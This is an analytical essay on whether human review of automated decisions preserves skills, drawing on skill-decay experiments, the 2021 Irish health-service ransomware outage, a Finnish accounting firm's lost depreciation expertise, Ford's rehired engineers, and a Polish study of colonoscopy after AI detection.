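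How realistic training needs to be is less certain. A report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) notes that people have often assumed, without specific data, that simulators must be highly realistic. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, distinguishes physical fidelity, such as identical screens, from cognitive fidelity, where the exercise demands the same thinking as the job. For example, a plain folder of confusing receipts would train an insurance adjuster better than a perfect copy of the claims screen, which would be useless if the first page of every practice file gave away the problem.

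### Which refreshers keep a skill

In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank of Ruhr University Bochum tested four kinds of refresher on a simulated waste-water plant. Participants learned to start the plant by performing 11 steps in a fixed order and with the right timing. A week later, some had a refresher of about 20 minutes and others had none. Everyone tried to start the plant again two weeks after the original training. Each group had about 22 people.

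In one experiment, one group practised the start-up again, while another demonstrated it as a test. Both refreshers helped preserve the skill, but the demonstration imposed a higher mental workload. In the other experiment, one group rehearsed the steps without operating the plant, and another took a test of their knowledge of the procedure. Both groups kept their knowledge but became moderately worse at starting the plant.

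An adjuster who can still explain how to value a floor may have become worse at doing it. The NRC uses both a written examination and an operating test, which guards against mistaking knowledge for skill.

Frank and Kluge later ran a larger comparison with 240 engineering students, of whom they analysed 226, and reported it in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018). They used three versions of the start-up. One had a fixed order, another branched according to conditions in the plant, and the third required two sequences at once. The practice group started the plant four times with the manual available. The test group had one attempt without it, and another group did written exercises. The table gives each group's mistakes two weeks after training, as a percentage of the possible mistakes.

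| Refresher after one week | Fixed order | Branching | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test without the manual | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three versions, people who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than people who had none, and practice worked better than a single test. The written exercises are especially relevant to human review because one of them asked participants to find errors in a written start-up sequence. People who did these exercises made somewhat fewer mistakes than people who had no refresher. But on the branching task they produced less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with 106 litres for the practice group. Finding errors was only one of seven exercises, so this is weak evidence about the effect of checking alone.

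Kluge also describes an experiment that comes closer to testing whether reviewing decisions keeps people able to take over. During a three-week gap, some participants returned for two 20-minute sessions of routine work on the simulated plant, which never required the start-up procedure, while others did not return. Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for unusual situations. This is evidence against the idea that any regular contact with a system preserves the skills needed when it fails. However, the participants were running a plant rather than judging its recommendations, and 40 minutes of routine work is very little compared with a year of it.

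A refresher may help mainly on the first attempt. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested 76 engineering students two weeks after training. On their first start-up, students who had practised since training produced about 267 litres of purified gas, against 138 for the others. By the third start-up, the groups no longer differed significantly. Each start-up lasted at most three minutes.

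A reactor crew may not get a third attempt, while an insurer could probably tolerate a few poor valuations on the first morning of an outage. But an adjuster might recover her skill much more slowly than the students at the simulated plant, who could see within minutes how much gas they had produced. If she undervalues a floor, she may hear nothing for weeks.

Students who had practised did not score significantly differently on a knowledge test the same day from those who had not, perhaps partly because they had all completed five start-ups first, which refreshed their memory. Half the students had also just gone through a stressful mock job interview. The stress did not measurably reduce their output, but they were worse at remembering to check and report a tank level. Staff who have to take over suddenly may similarly manage the main task but neglect the monitoring around it.

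All these experiments used gaps of two or three weeks, and the 2018 and 2019 participants were novices. Frank and Kluge warn against applying their results to gaps of months or years. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviewed 58 studies with an average gap of about 17 weeks and found that even minor refreshers reduced the loss of complex cognitive skills. How often people need refreshers is unclear. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* describes medical studies in which skills lasted 14 months and others in which they had declined after six months. An annual test is a reasonable choice, but this research doesn't show that it's the right interval.

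### Simulators compared with live review

Live review exposes people only to the cases that happen to arrive. If one claim in 5,000 concerns a flooded factory, an adjuster who checks 20 claims a day will see about one a year. A simulator could give her three in a morning. She could get them all wrong without hurting a policyholder, and learn immediately what her mistakes were.

Simulator training takes staff away from their normal work, and somebody has to write the exercises and keep them up to date. Scenarios also become predictable, as the Air France crew's airspeed exercise was. A nuclear crew that has seen the same leak five times may remember the exercise instead of diagnosing the fault. Crews also know that examiners are watching, so a good score shows what they can do when alert but is weaker evidence of how they would react after six quiet hours on a night shift.

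Live cases are more varied than simulated ones and arrive without warning. Reviewing them may also catch a mistake before it harms someone, which simulator training cannot do. Little is known about how to keep people skilled at overseeing work they do not perform. PNNL found little information on training for such roles because most research on simulator fidelity concerns people who operate equipment or directly supervise its operation.

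Live review is not a realistic alternative to simulator training for rare reactor emergencies, whatever the cost. For an insurer, the comparison depends on cost. If 4,000 claims arrive each day and careful checking takes five minutes per claim, checking them all would occupy about 42 adjusters full-time. Giving each of those adjusters four days of practice a year would take less than 2% of their working time, excluding the cost of preparing the exercises. Checking every claim would be a very expensive way to maintain skills if that were its only purpose.

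Cheaper simulators may be good enough for some of this practice. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates US rail safety, already grants waivers that let companies replace some in-person training with simple virtual simulators, but only for refreshers.

### Replaying old cases

An office can build a basic simulator from its own archive by giving staff old cases with the software's answer removed, recording their decisions, and comparing them with what later turned out to be true. Unlike a power plant, the office can also mix these cases into the ordinary queue, so that staff don't know which ones are tests.

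Practice on past cases works best when the file contains everything the original decision-maker could see and a reliable answer later came from another source. An adjuster can estimate the cost of repairing a ruined kitchen floor from old photographs, then compare her figure with the builder's final invoice. A tax inspector can assess a return that a full audit has since settled. A doctor can read an old scan and check the reading against the diagnosis from a later biopsy.

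Testing may even preserve these skills better than it did at the simulated plant. Psychologists have often found that people remember material better after recalling it in a test than after studying it again. Frank and Kluge did not find this advantage, and report that colleagues suggested to them that it is more likely with fixed material than with a process that changes as people act. An old claim file is fixed material, though none of these experiments used one.

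Replaying a past case works poorly when the case would have changed in response to the person handling it. An adjuster interviewing a policyholder chooses each question after hearing the last answer, but a transcript contains answers only to the questions someone else asked. The same problem arises in negotiations and home visits. To practise these, trainees need an actor or an interactive simulation that can respond plausibly to whatever they do, as the reactor simulator must.

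Other decisions have no known right answer to compare with. An archive can show how much an insurer paid for a policyholder's distress, but not how much it should have paid. Staff can check their figure against the views of several experienced colleagues, though the whole profession could be wrong. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but never whether the applicants it refused would have. If it replays only the accepted cases, staff get little practice at recognising when a refusal would be a mistake.

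Archives also go out of date. When applicants use a simulator to gain experience of the controls, the NRC requires it to model the reactor's most recent load of fuel. An insurer would have to update its old claims for current building costs and policy terms. It would also need to keep collecting invoices and independent inspections after the software took over. Otherwise its newer files would contain only the software's answers, and adjusters who practised on them would learn to reproduce its mistakes.

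## Hospitals when their computer systems fail

A hospital's record system stores each patient's history, sends orders to the laboratory and returns the results, but clinicians usually still make the diagnosis and choose the treatment. When the system fails, they therefore still have the kind of skill that supporters of required review want to protect. Outages are a good test of how much clinicians can do with that skill when they lose the records and communication the system provides.

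### Ireland, May 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and about 130,000 staff. At 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, criminals who had been inside its network for eight weeks set off ransomware, which locks files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. The HSE switched off all its computer systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review, describes what followed, based on interviews with more than 190 people.

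Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, email and networked phones all at once. That morning 31 of the 54 hospitals announced cancellations, and radiotherapy stopped at the HSE's five centres. Emergency care continued, and the attack did not affect the ambulance service.

Clinicians went back to pen and paper. They ordered laboratory tests on handwritten forms, which someone carried to the laboratory, where staff entered the details manually. Results came back in much the same way. Hospitals tracked free beds on whiteboards, or in spreadsheets on laptops not connected to the network. Many patients received a temporary record number.

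Most of the failures PwC describes came from missing information, not from poor medical judgement. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, unaware that the patient had already had the operation. One hospital could not see its appointments and did not know what to do with people who arrived without their appointment letter. Four maternity hospitals switched to paper charts but could not look up patients' histories. Some cancer patients were halfway through radiotherapy when their hospitals lost access to their treatment plans. The hospitals could not safely continue without new scans, and some got these from private facilities nearby.

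On 20 May the attackers posted a key that unlocked the files, but a month after the attack the HSE had restored only about half of its applications. By 21 September, more than four months after the attack, it had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. PwC thought it highly likely that recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key.

### What the Irish hospitals lacked

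The HSE had planned for sudden rushes of patients from storms, pandemics and serious accidents, and had assumed that its computers would keep working. Some hospitals had manual procedures for particular systems, but had mostly designed them for short interruptions. The maternity hospitals, for example, had prepared for a brief outage during an upgrade. Some sites kept their plans only on computers, with no printed copies.

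Nobody had settled in advance who could make which decisions. The HSE disconnected the national systems on its own authority, and some hospitals complained that it had not considered how heavily they depended on those systems. Some hospitals and community services went against HSE guidance when they thought that was best locally. Some patients heard that they should come in unless told otherwise, and others that they should stay at home unless told to come. Doctors, nurses and midwives did not receive a clinical indemnity, which covers legal claims over their care, until a week into the outage. An insurance adjuster could face a similar obstacle if she knew what a ruined floor was worth but had no authority to pay the claim without the software's approval.

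The HSE also had no list of which systems to restore first. The early recovery followed technical priorities, and managers did not formally prioritise the systems that patient care depended on until the eleventh day. Some applications listed as restored in progress reports did not work because they relied on others that were still down. Problems with the log-in system, among others, held up the main patient administration system for more than two weeks.

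The outage did expose one gap in skill. Some staff had never worked with paper records and risked missing information because the layout was unfamiliar. This is a modest form of never-skilling, since an excellent nurse may still not know where to look in a paper chart. Staff in community services, many of whom still used paper, adapted quickly. PwC judged that the parts of the health service that relied on paper were arguably the best equipped for a long outage.

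Reviewing a computer's decisions would not have closed this gap, because a doctor who checks recommendations on a screen uses the system's own search, layout and patient history, and gets no practice at managing without them.

Staff were also tired after more than a year of dealing with Covid-19, and managers recognised a risk of burnout among those responding to the attack. The extra work continued after the systems returned, because someone had to enter the paper records, some of which were probably duplicated, incomplete or wrong. The HSE also had to track down information that staff had shared through personal email and WhatsApp, and either transfer or delete it.

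PwC could not say how much harm patients suffered. Many records were still on paper, and the effects of the attack were hard to separate from those of the pandemic and a shortage of consultants. Its detailed evidence also came from a sample of nine hospitals and two community organisations.

### How ransomware affects patients

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimates the effects of ransomware on American hospitals and their patients. According to an earlier draft by McGlave and colleagues, the researchers compiled a database of attacks on healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021 and found 74 that affected a total of 163 hospitals. They linked these attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

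Hospitals handled 17–24% fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In their draft, McGlave and colleagues found that 26% fewer patients arrived by ambulance and that revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. About as many clinicians were providing care as before, but they treated fewer patients.

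An American hospital's fallback capacity in a complete outage is probably lower than the average of about 80% of normal workload, because that average includes many attacks that caused little or no disruption. Fallback capacity also includes only work of acceptable quality, and more patients died.

To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. The first group would be sicker even without an attack, because seriously ill people stay longer and so are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals.

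They did this with two comparison groups, one of similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state and one of hospitals that attackers would hit at least five weeks later. The table gives the results from the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

| Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Without the two largest attacks |
|---|---|---|
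| Similar hospitals in the same state | 1.27 (0.4 to 2.1) | 1.15 (0.0 to 2.3) |
| Hospitals attacked later | 1.40 (0.5 to 2.3) | 1.26 (0.1 to 2.4) |

Deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%, from a base of somewhat under 4 in 100. The ranges are wide, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger, but both comparisons show an increase. SecureWorld (2024) reported an early estimate of a total of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years.

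The design is strong because hospitals cannot anticipate an attack and send their sickest patients elsewhere. Attack timing also showed no clear relation to how busy a hospital had been the week before or how many of its patients had died. But the claims cover only patients in traditional Medicare, so they leave out younger people. In the draft, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which leaves some doubt about how many of the patients who died in hospital would otherwise have lived much longer.

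The study also can't show which system's absence harmed patients. A patient might have died because a test result came late, because a monitor no longer sent its readings to the nurses' station, or because staff were overstretched. Loss of medical skill is an unlikely explanation, since these clinicians had been treating patients the day before.

Other hospitals took in many of the patients who would normally have gone to the attacked ones. McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits across the whole local area did not fall, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. A region therefore still has spare capacity after a local attack, but it may not during a national outage such as Ireland's. If every hospital in a city used the same supplier's software to read scans, a failure at the supplier would mean that none of them could take in the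 others' patients while working normally.

### Smaller failures

Most outages are much shorter and are not caused by criminals. A study in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association looked for harm and near misses in the safety reports that hospital staff file. Of 80,381 reports, 76 explicitly described an event linked to downtime, a period when the electronic record system is unavailable. The reports came from a large health system on the American east coast over three years and included planned downtime, according to Davis, in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*. About half of the 76 concerned the laboratory, and the biggest difficulty was identifying patients correctly.

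The low count of 76 reports is a poor measure of how dangerous downtime is. Staff file reports voluntarily and may have less time to do so during an outage, and some may not mention that the computers were down. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many hours of downtime the hospitals had. The reports are more useful for showing where things go wrong, and they are consistent with PwC's account of Ireland, where staff also struggled to match tests and records to the right person.

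Outages also slow staff down. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of research on record systems, cites a comparison of surgical patients who were and were not exposed to downtime. Those exposed spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. Surgeons operate by hand whether or not the record system works, so the delay probably came from the work around the operation.

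*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports that workload rose substantially when the record system failed. The effect on crowding varied. Two of the sites switched to paper and a third to a spreadsheet, so some of the measured differences may come from how staff recorded arrivals and departures.

### What a downtime drill contains

A good drill starts when someone with the authority to declare an outage announces it, through a channel that does not depend on the failed system, and tells staff who is in charge. The hospital needs a rule for when to declare an outage, because an extremely slow system can be as useless as one that has stopped.

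Ward staff then find the paper forms and open a read-only copy of recent records, which shows patients' histories and medicines. They register an imaginary patient under a temporary number, order a blood test by hand and send someone to the laboratory with it. If they do this at a realistic pace, managers can learn how many extra people they would need to carry forms and answer phones. Afterwards, staff enter everything from the paper forms into the record system and check that each result is in the right patient's file. This last step is easy to skip in a drill, but in Ireland staff were still doing it months after the attack.

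*EHR Downtime* (2017) gives guidelines for unexpected failures. It was written by a task force of AMC PSO, an American patient-safety organisation for academic hospitals. The task force advises hospitals to hold drills at different times and places, and to have every clinician take part in one. A night nurse who has only heard about the drill from day-shift colleagues may not know which cupboard holds the forms. Clinicians should also consider which systems depend on one another, since such dependencies delayed the Irish recovery.

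American hospitals have to plan for outages. The security rule under HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, requires a contingency plan, according to ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide from the federal office for health information technology. The guide itself is voluntary and goes further than the rule in some respects. Its checklist asks hospitals to do the following, among other things:

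- keep paper forms that can replace the record system's main functions
- back up patient data regularly and test the backups
- have procedures for identifying patients before, during and after an outage
- train staff in downtime procedures and test them
- communicate through a channel that doesn't rely on the record system's own infrastructure
- investigate any unexpected outage that lasts more than 24 hours

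Much of this list seems to match what the HSE lacked. That makes the advice plausible, but it does not show that hospitals that follow it do better in a real outage. ONC bases its guides on published evidence and expert opinion, and AMC PSO describes its guidelines as based on consensus and supported by the literature. The emergency-department study concluded that preparation and backup routines were "most likely" important, but it was observational and could not establish the cause of the differences it found.

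PwC offers some indirect support for drills. Staff who had rehearsed a manual procedure, as some clinicians had for switching to paper, could use it at once. But many of these procedures covered only a short outage of a single system, and were inadequate when everything was down for weeks. A one-hour drill can teach staff where the forms are without showing whether they could work on paper for a month.

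A better test would use a supplier failure that affects many hospitals on the same day. Researchers could compare delays, misidentified patients and deaths at hospitals that had recently held a drill with those at hospitals that had not. They would have to allow for how the hospitals had performed before the outage, because well-run hospitals may be more likely to hold drills.

### Losing records and losing judgement

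Paper could substitute for much of what the Irish hospitals lost, because most of it was stored information and messages. Staff can send an order to the laboratory on a handwritten form, though this is slower and leads to more mistakes.

Paper can't replace software that makes a judgement. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read chest X-rays and a doctor approves each reading. If the AI goes down, staff can still write the request by hand and carry the image across the building, but the hospital needs a trained person or another system to decide whether the shadow on the lung is a tumour, unless the patient can wait.

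Many systems both store information and automate some judgement. An electronic record may warn a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs, for example, and a paper prescription does not replace that small judgement. The radiotherapy plans lost in Ireland were stored information, but they contained the results of skilled work. Hospitals that could not retrieve a plan needed new scans before they could safely continue treatment, so losing the record also created a need for equipment and expertise.

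A second system is a useful fallback only if it does not fail along with the first. Two products may run on the same cloud service or take their images from the same archive. The attack in Ireland disabled many applications at once because so many of them shared a network. Trained people are less exposed to this kind of failure, which is a reason to keep them, but they also need to see the image.

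Requiring doctors to review AI readings would meet at most part of a hospital's needs in an outage. Even if reviewing kept doctors able to interpret X-rays, the hospital would still need a way to retrieve the images, identify the patients and authorise the doctors to report without the software. It would also need enough doctors for the number of X-rays, which may have grown since the hospital started using AI.

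Current guidance focuses on records. The 2025 edition of ONC's *SAFER Guides* adds advice on AI-enabled systems to the guide on how hospitals organise their responsibilities. But none of the 13 practices on the contingency-planning checklist involves checking whether staff can still make judgements that software normally makes for them. A hospital could complete the checklist and run a flawless drill with paper forms, then find in a real outage that nobody on the night shift can read X-rays without the software.

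## An accounting firm that switched off its software

When the Irish hospitals lost their computers, clinicians still knew how to treat patients but could not look up their records. A Finnish accounting firm had the opposite problem in 2015. It chose when to replace a piece of software and could still open its old files, but some of its experienced accountants no longer knew how to do the work the software had done for them.

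*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), first described the case. Their later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), covered it again with more interviews. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and does accounting for other companies, including energy companies with complicated books. The researchers keep its name secret and give its staff pseudonyms.

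### Depreciation by hand and by software

Fixed assets are things a company owns and uses for years, such as machines, cars and buildings. Each year the company writes off part of their cost as depreciation. In Finland the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return, and the accountant has to track the difference.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts write off €10,000 a year, while its tax return deducts a quarter of the remaining value each year. In the first year the tax return deducts €25,000, which is €15,000 more than the accounts. In the second year it deducts €18,750, and the total gap grows to €23,750. If nobody records these gaps, the accounts and the tax returns stop matching, and the error becomes harder to trace every year. The rules change often and the tax office gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn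 the work mainly by doing it.

The firm's software did nearly all of the asset accounting. An accountant entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The software then calculated the figures for the accounts and the tax return, allocated the difference between the two, and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed.

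The two papers differ on how long the firm used the software. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote that it had been in place for over a decade, with a timeline running from 2005 to 2015. In 2023, they said the firm used it for seven years, starting in 2008. The 2023 account is probably right, because the team leader who managed the installation had just joined the firm at the time, and they list him with nine years' service when the interviews began in 2016.

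### What the accountants stopped doing

The accountants still entered the data, sent the reports to the tax office and were legally responsible for them. Misconduct in tax reporting can lead to extra tax for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

Even so, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants' attention lapsed in three areas. One was awareness of the activity itself. They lost track of what happened between entering data and getting the report, and they rarely opened the function that explained the software's calculations.

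They also stopped keeping their knowledge up to date. An accountant the researchers call Amy often tuned out during training on new tax rules, because the supplier would build the changes into the software anyway. Finally, they stopped assessing the output, and submitted reports without examining them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the software's suggested answer.

The managers had partly foreseen this. They made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside courses and then taught the others. But they only encouraged the other accountants to attend the courses, and nobody assessed their skills.

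### How the loss came to light

In 2015 managers decided to run all the firm's accounting on a single system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel. The key user was unhappy with the decision and left soon afterwards. By then, the other accountants had largely lost their own expertise.

The accountants had told managers which features they wanted in the new system, but they could not ask for functions they did not know the old one had. In the 2018 paper, one accountant recalls that the firm decided to leave out the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, which people had described as a "luxury feature".

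Nobody made the allocations by hand because nobody realised they were necessary. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. The 2018 paper reports that two years of allocations were missing. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures, and the firm had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier to correct them.

An insurer could make a similar mistake. Suppose its software reclaims part of each payment from the insurer of the plumber who caused the leak. An adjuster who only approves payments never sees that step. If the software were withdrawn, she might price every floor correctly, yet the insurer could still lose money on every claim because nobody was asking the plumbers' insurers to pay.

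### Why nobody noticed

While the software was running, an accountant who understood depreciation and one who had forgotten it produced the same correct report. The tax office had routinely queried the firm's reports but now seldom had reason to, so the accountants lost feedback that might have exposed gaps in their knowledge. Managers saw fewer errors and more time for other work. A test with the software switched off might have revealed the problem, but the firm had no obvious reason to run one.

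The explanation function may even have encouraged the accountants to rely on the software. They knew they could look up the reasoning at any time, so they felt less need to know it themselves.

The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, was surprised by how little her staff knew. When she asked one accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

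Some of the missing skill had never been learned (never-skilling). The 2018 paper describes one accountant who had not done this work before the software arrived, so she had no manual skills to lose. Managers could not easily have told her apart from a deskilled colleague, since both did the job well with the software.

### Complacency or lack of practice

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with causal loops, in which an effect feeds back on its own cause. They start with the burden of difficult work. An accountant can reduce it by concentrating on the work until she becomes good at it, which takes time, or by leaving the work to the software, which helps immediately.

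Relying on the software makes an accountant complacent, so she pays less attention to the work and her skill fades. She then finds the work harder to do alone and has more reason to rely on the software. The software also improves the firm's performance, so managers see little need to enforce training, and the accountants pay even less attention.

This account is plausible, but the researchers built the model after hearing what had happened, adapting a known pattern called "shifting the burden". They presented the model to professional accountants, who found it relevant to their own work. Their response is some reassurance, but it does not test whether complacency caused the loss of skill.

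A simpler explanation is that the accountants forgot how to calculate depreciation because they stopped doing it. I think the distinction matters a great deal for required review. If complacency caused the loss of skill, accountants who had kept checking the reports carefully might have kept their skills. If lack of practice caused it, checking would have helped only to the extent that it made them redo the calculations. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the same accountants stopped both calculating and checking.

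The evidence has other limits. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews held between 2016 and 2020 with 16 people. Thirteen of the people worked at the firm, two at the software supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers were asking about automation in general and came across the lost skills by accident. Only four of the 16 had lost skills themselves.

Those four were recalling what they had known and done years earlier. Nobody had tested their unaided performance before the software arrived or after it left, and there was no similar firm for comparison, so we can't tell how much skill they had lost. The missing allocations are stronger evidence than the recollections, because outsiders noticed the errors. But a badly planned switch could have led even skilled accountants to overlook a step they had not performed for years.

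### How they relearned the work

The accountants could still view old client records in an offline copy of the software. They also exported its tax forms to Excel and tried to work out how it had calculated the figures, which solved some of the simpler cases. They studied the software's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

Managers organised workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to chamber of commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote their own manuals so that others could use the knowledge. One accountant, who had previously done mostly basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and did not welcome the change.

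By mid-2017, around two years after the firm decided to retire the software, the staff's skills were clearly improving. Early experiments on skill decay found that people relearn skills faster than they first learned them, but nobody measured whether the staff did.

The firm's recovery also depended on consultants from the software's supplier, which was still in business and willing to sell its expertise even though the firm had dropped its product. If the supplier had gone bankrupt, the firm would have lost the software and the consultants at the same time.

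It isn't obvious that the firm should have kept all its accountants in practice. The software saved them time and prevented errors for years, and neither paper estimates the cost of the mistakes, courses and consultants that followed. In the 2018 paper, the accounting manager thought the return to manual work was partly good, because staff had to understand what they were doing. He also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the best option.

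The firm had in effect chosen a cheaper option, which was to rely on one specialist. That arrangement failed when the specialist left. Having two or three specialists regularly do some of the work by hand would have been safer, and might still have cost much less than keeping everybody in practice.

### Responsibility without checking

Although the accountants remained responsible for every report, they often approved reports without checking them carefully. A rule that only required an accountant to approve each report would therefore have changed little.

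Supporters of required review could answer that the firm never tried real review. They have some support from the relearning period, when one accountant found it "painstaking" to verify tax figures in Excel but said that it made the whole process clearer. However, she was recalculating the figures, which is closer to doing the work than to reading a finished report.

An accountant who rebuilt one client's figures from scratch every few months would probably have discovered the allocation step that the firm missed after switching off its software. Someone who checked finished reports for mistakes might never have noticed the step, because the software always performed it correctly.

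### Ford's veteran engineers

An organisation that has lost expertise can also try to hire it back. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that the carmaker hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, after costly quality problems. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford (2026) put the number at roughly 300 in its own announcement. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) reports that Ford promoted some of the specialists from within.

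Ford's executives attributed part of the trouble to automation. In TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra says the company had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, says Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

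Ford lost skilled people, whereas the accounting firm kept its people but their skills faded. Carscoops traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs. Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, reports that many of the most experienced engineers left before Ford could use their knowledge. These accounts contain no sign that using AI made the remaining engineers worse at their jobs.

Ford also kept its AI. According to Rogelberg, the company uses cameras and AI in 33 plants to check details such as hose and electrical connections. The veterans have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. They also train younger staff and run mandatory weekly design reviews.

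Ford values these reviews, which are a demanding form of checking. But the reviewers can spot a weak design because they have spent decades designing parts. Their success does not show that a new engineer could learn the same judgement by reviewing designs, or that the veterans would keep theirs indefinitely if they only reviewed.

Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of problems in new cars, up from tenth a year earlier. But the survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America. Ford also credits other changes for the improvement, including closer work with suppliers, more software testing and the replacement of about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its engineering, supply chain and manufacturing operations. It is hard to know how much the veterans contributed.

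A company can rehire its experts only while they are still available. Some retire for good, and others may be out of practice after years away from the work. Hiring from suppliers or competitors works only if those companies still employ people who learned to do the job without the software. If every insurer adopted the same claims software in the same year, none would have practised adjusters for the others to hire a decade later. Bainbridge raised this concern about plants that relied on former manual operators, and it can apply to a whole industry. Ford needed three years to assemble its specialists, so rehiring may help after a company withdraws its software but is of little use during an outage.

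## Colonoscopy in Poland: unaided detection after AI arrived

Nobody tested the Finnish accountants before their software arrived, so how much skill they lost is unknown. Colonoscopy is easier to study because doctors already have a standard measure of how often they find precancerous growths. A 2025 study used this measure to compare experienced Polish doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI.

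### Adenomas and the software that marks them

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen for polyps, which are small growths. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so removing them helps prevent cancer.

The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends heavily on the patients. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so a clinic's rate can fall simply because it starts seeing younger patients.

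Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms are common, with some studies counting 26 or 27 per examination, most of them momentary. The software still seems to help doctors find adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

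Endoscopists who use the software still do the whole job themselves, including steering the tube. The software prompts them on the screen, but it can mark only what the camera shows. Endoscopists are therefore much more involved than an insurance adjuster who reads a finished recommendation.

### What happened at the four centres

Four Polish centres introduced detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a trial of AI in bowel-cancer screening. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the software arrived. The comparison left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies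 and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648) afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and differences between doctors. The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

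The unaided detection rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The table gives the rates, with the later ones calculated from the published totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
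| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the detection rate falls from 24.7% before AI arrived to 20.2% afterwards, and chance alone could explain a fall of that size. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that had an unusually good autumn by chance would probably have done worse in the winter anyway.

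The fall also varied among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women therefore account for most of the overall decline, although they performed only about a quarter of the examinations. Most doctors found adenomas less often than before and only four improved, but many had too few patients for their individual results to be reliable.

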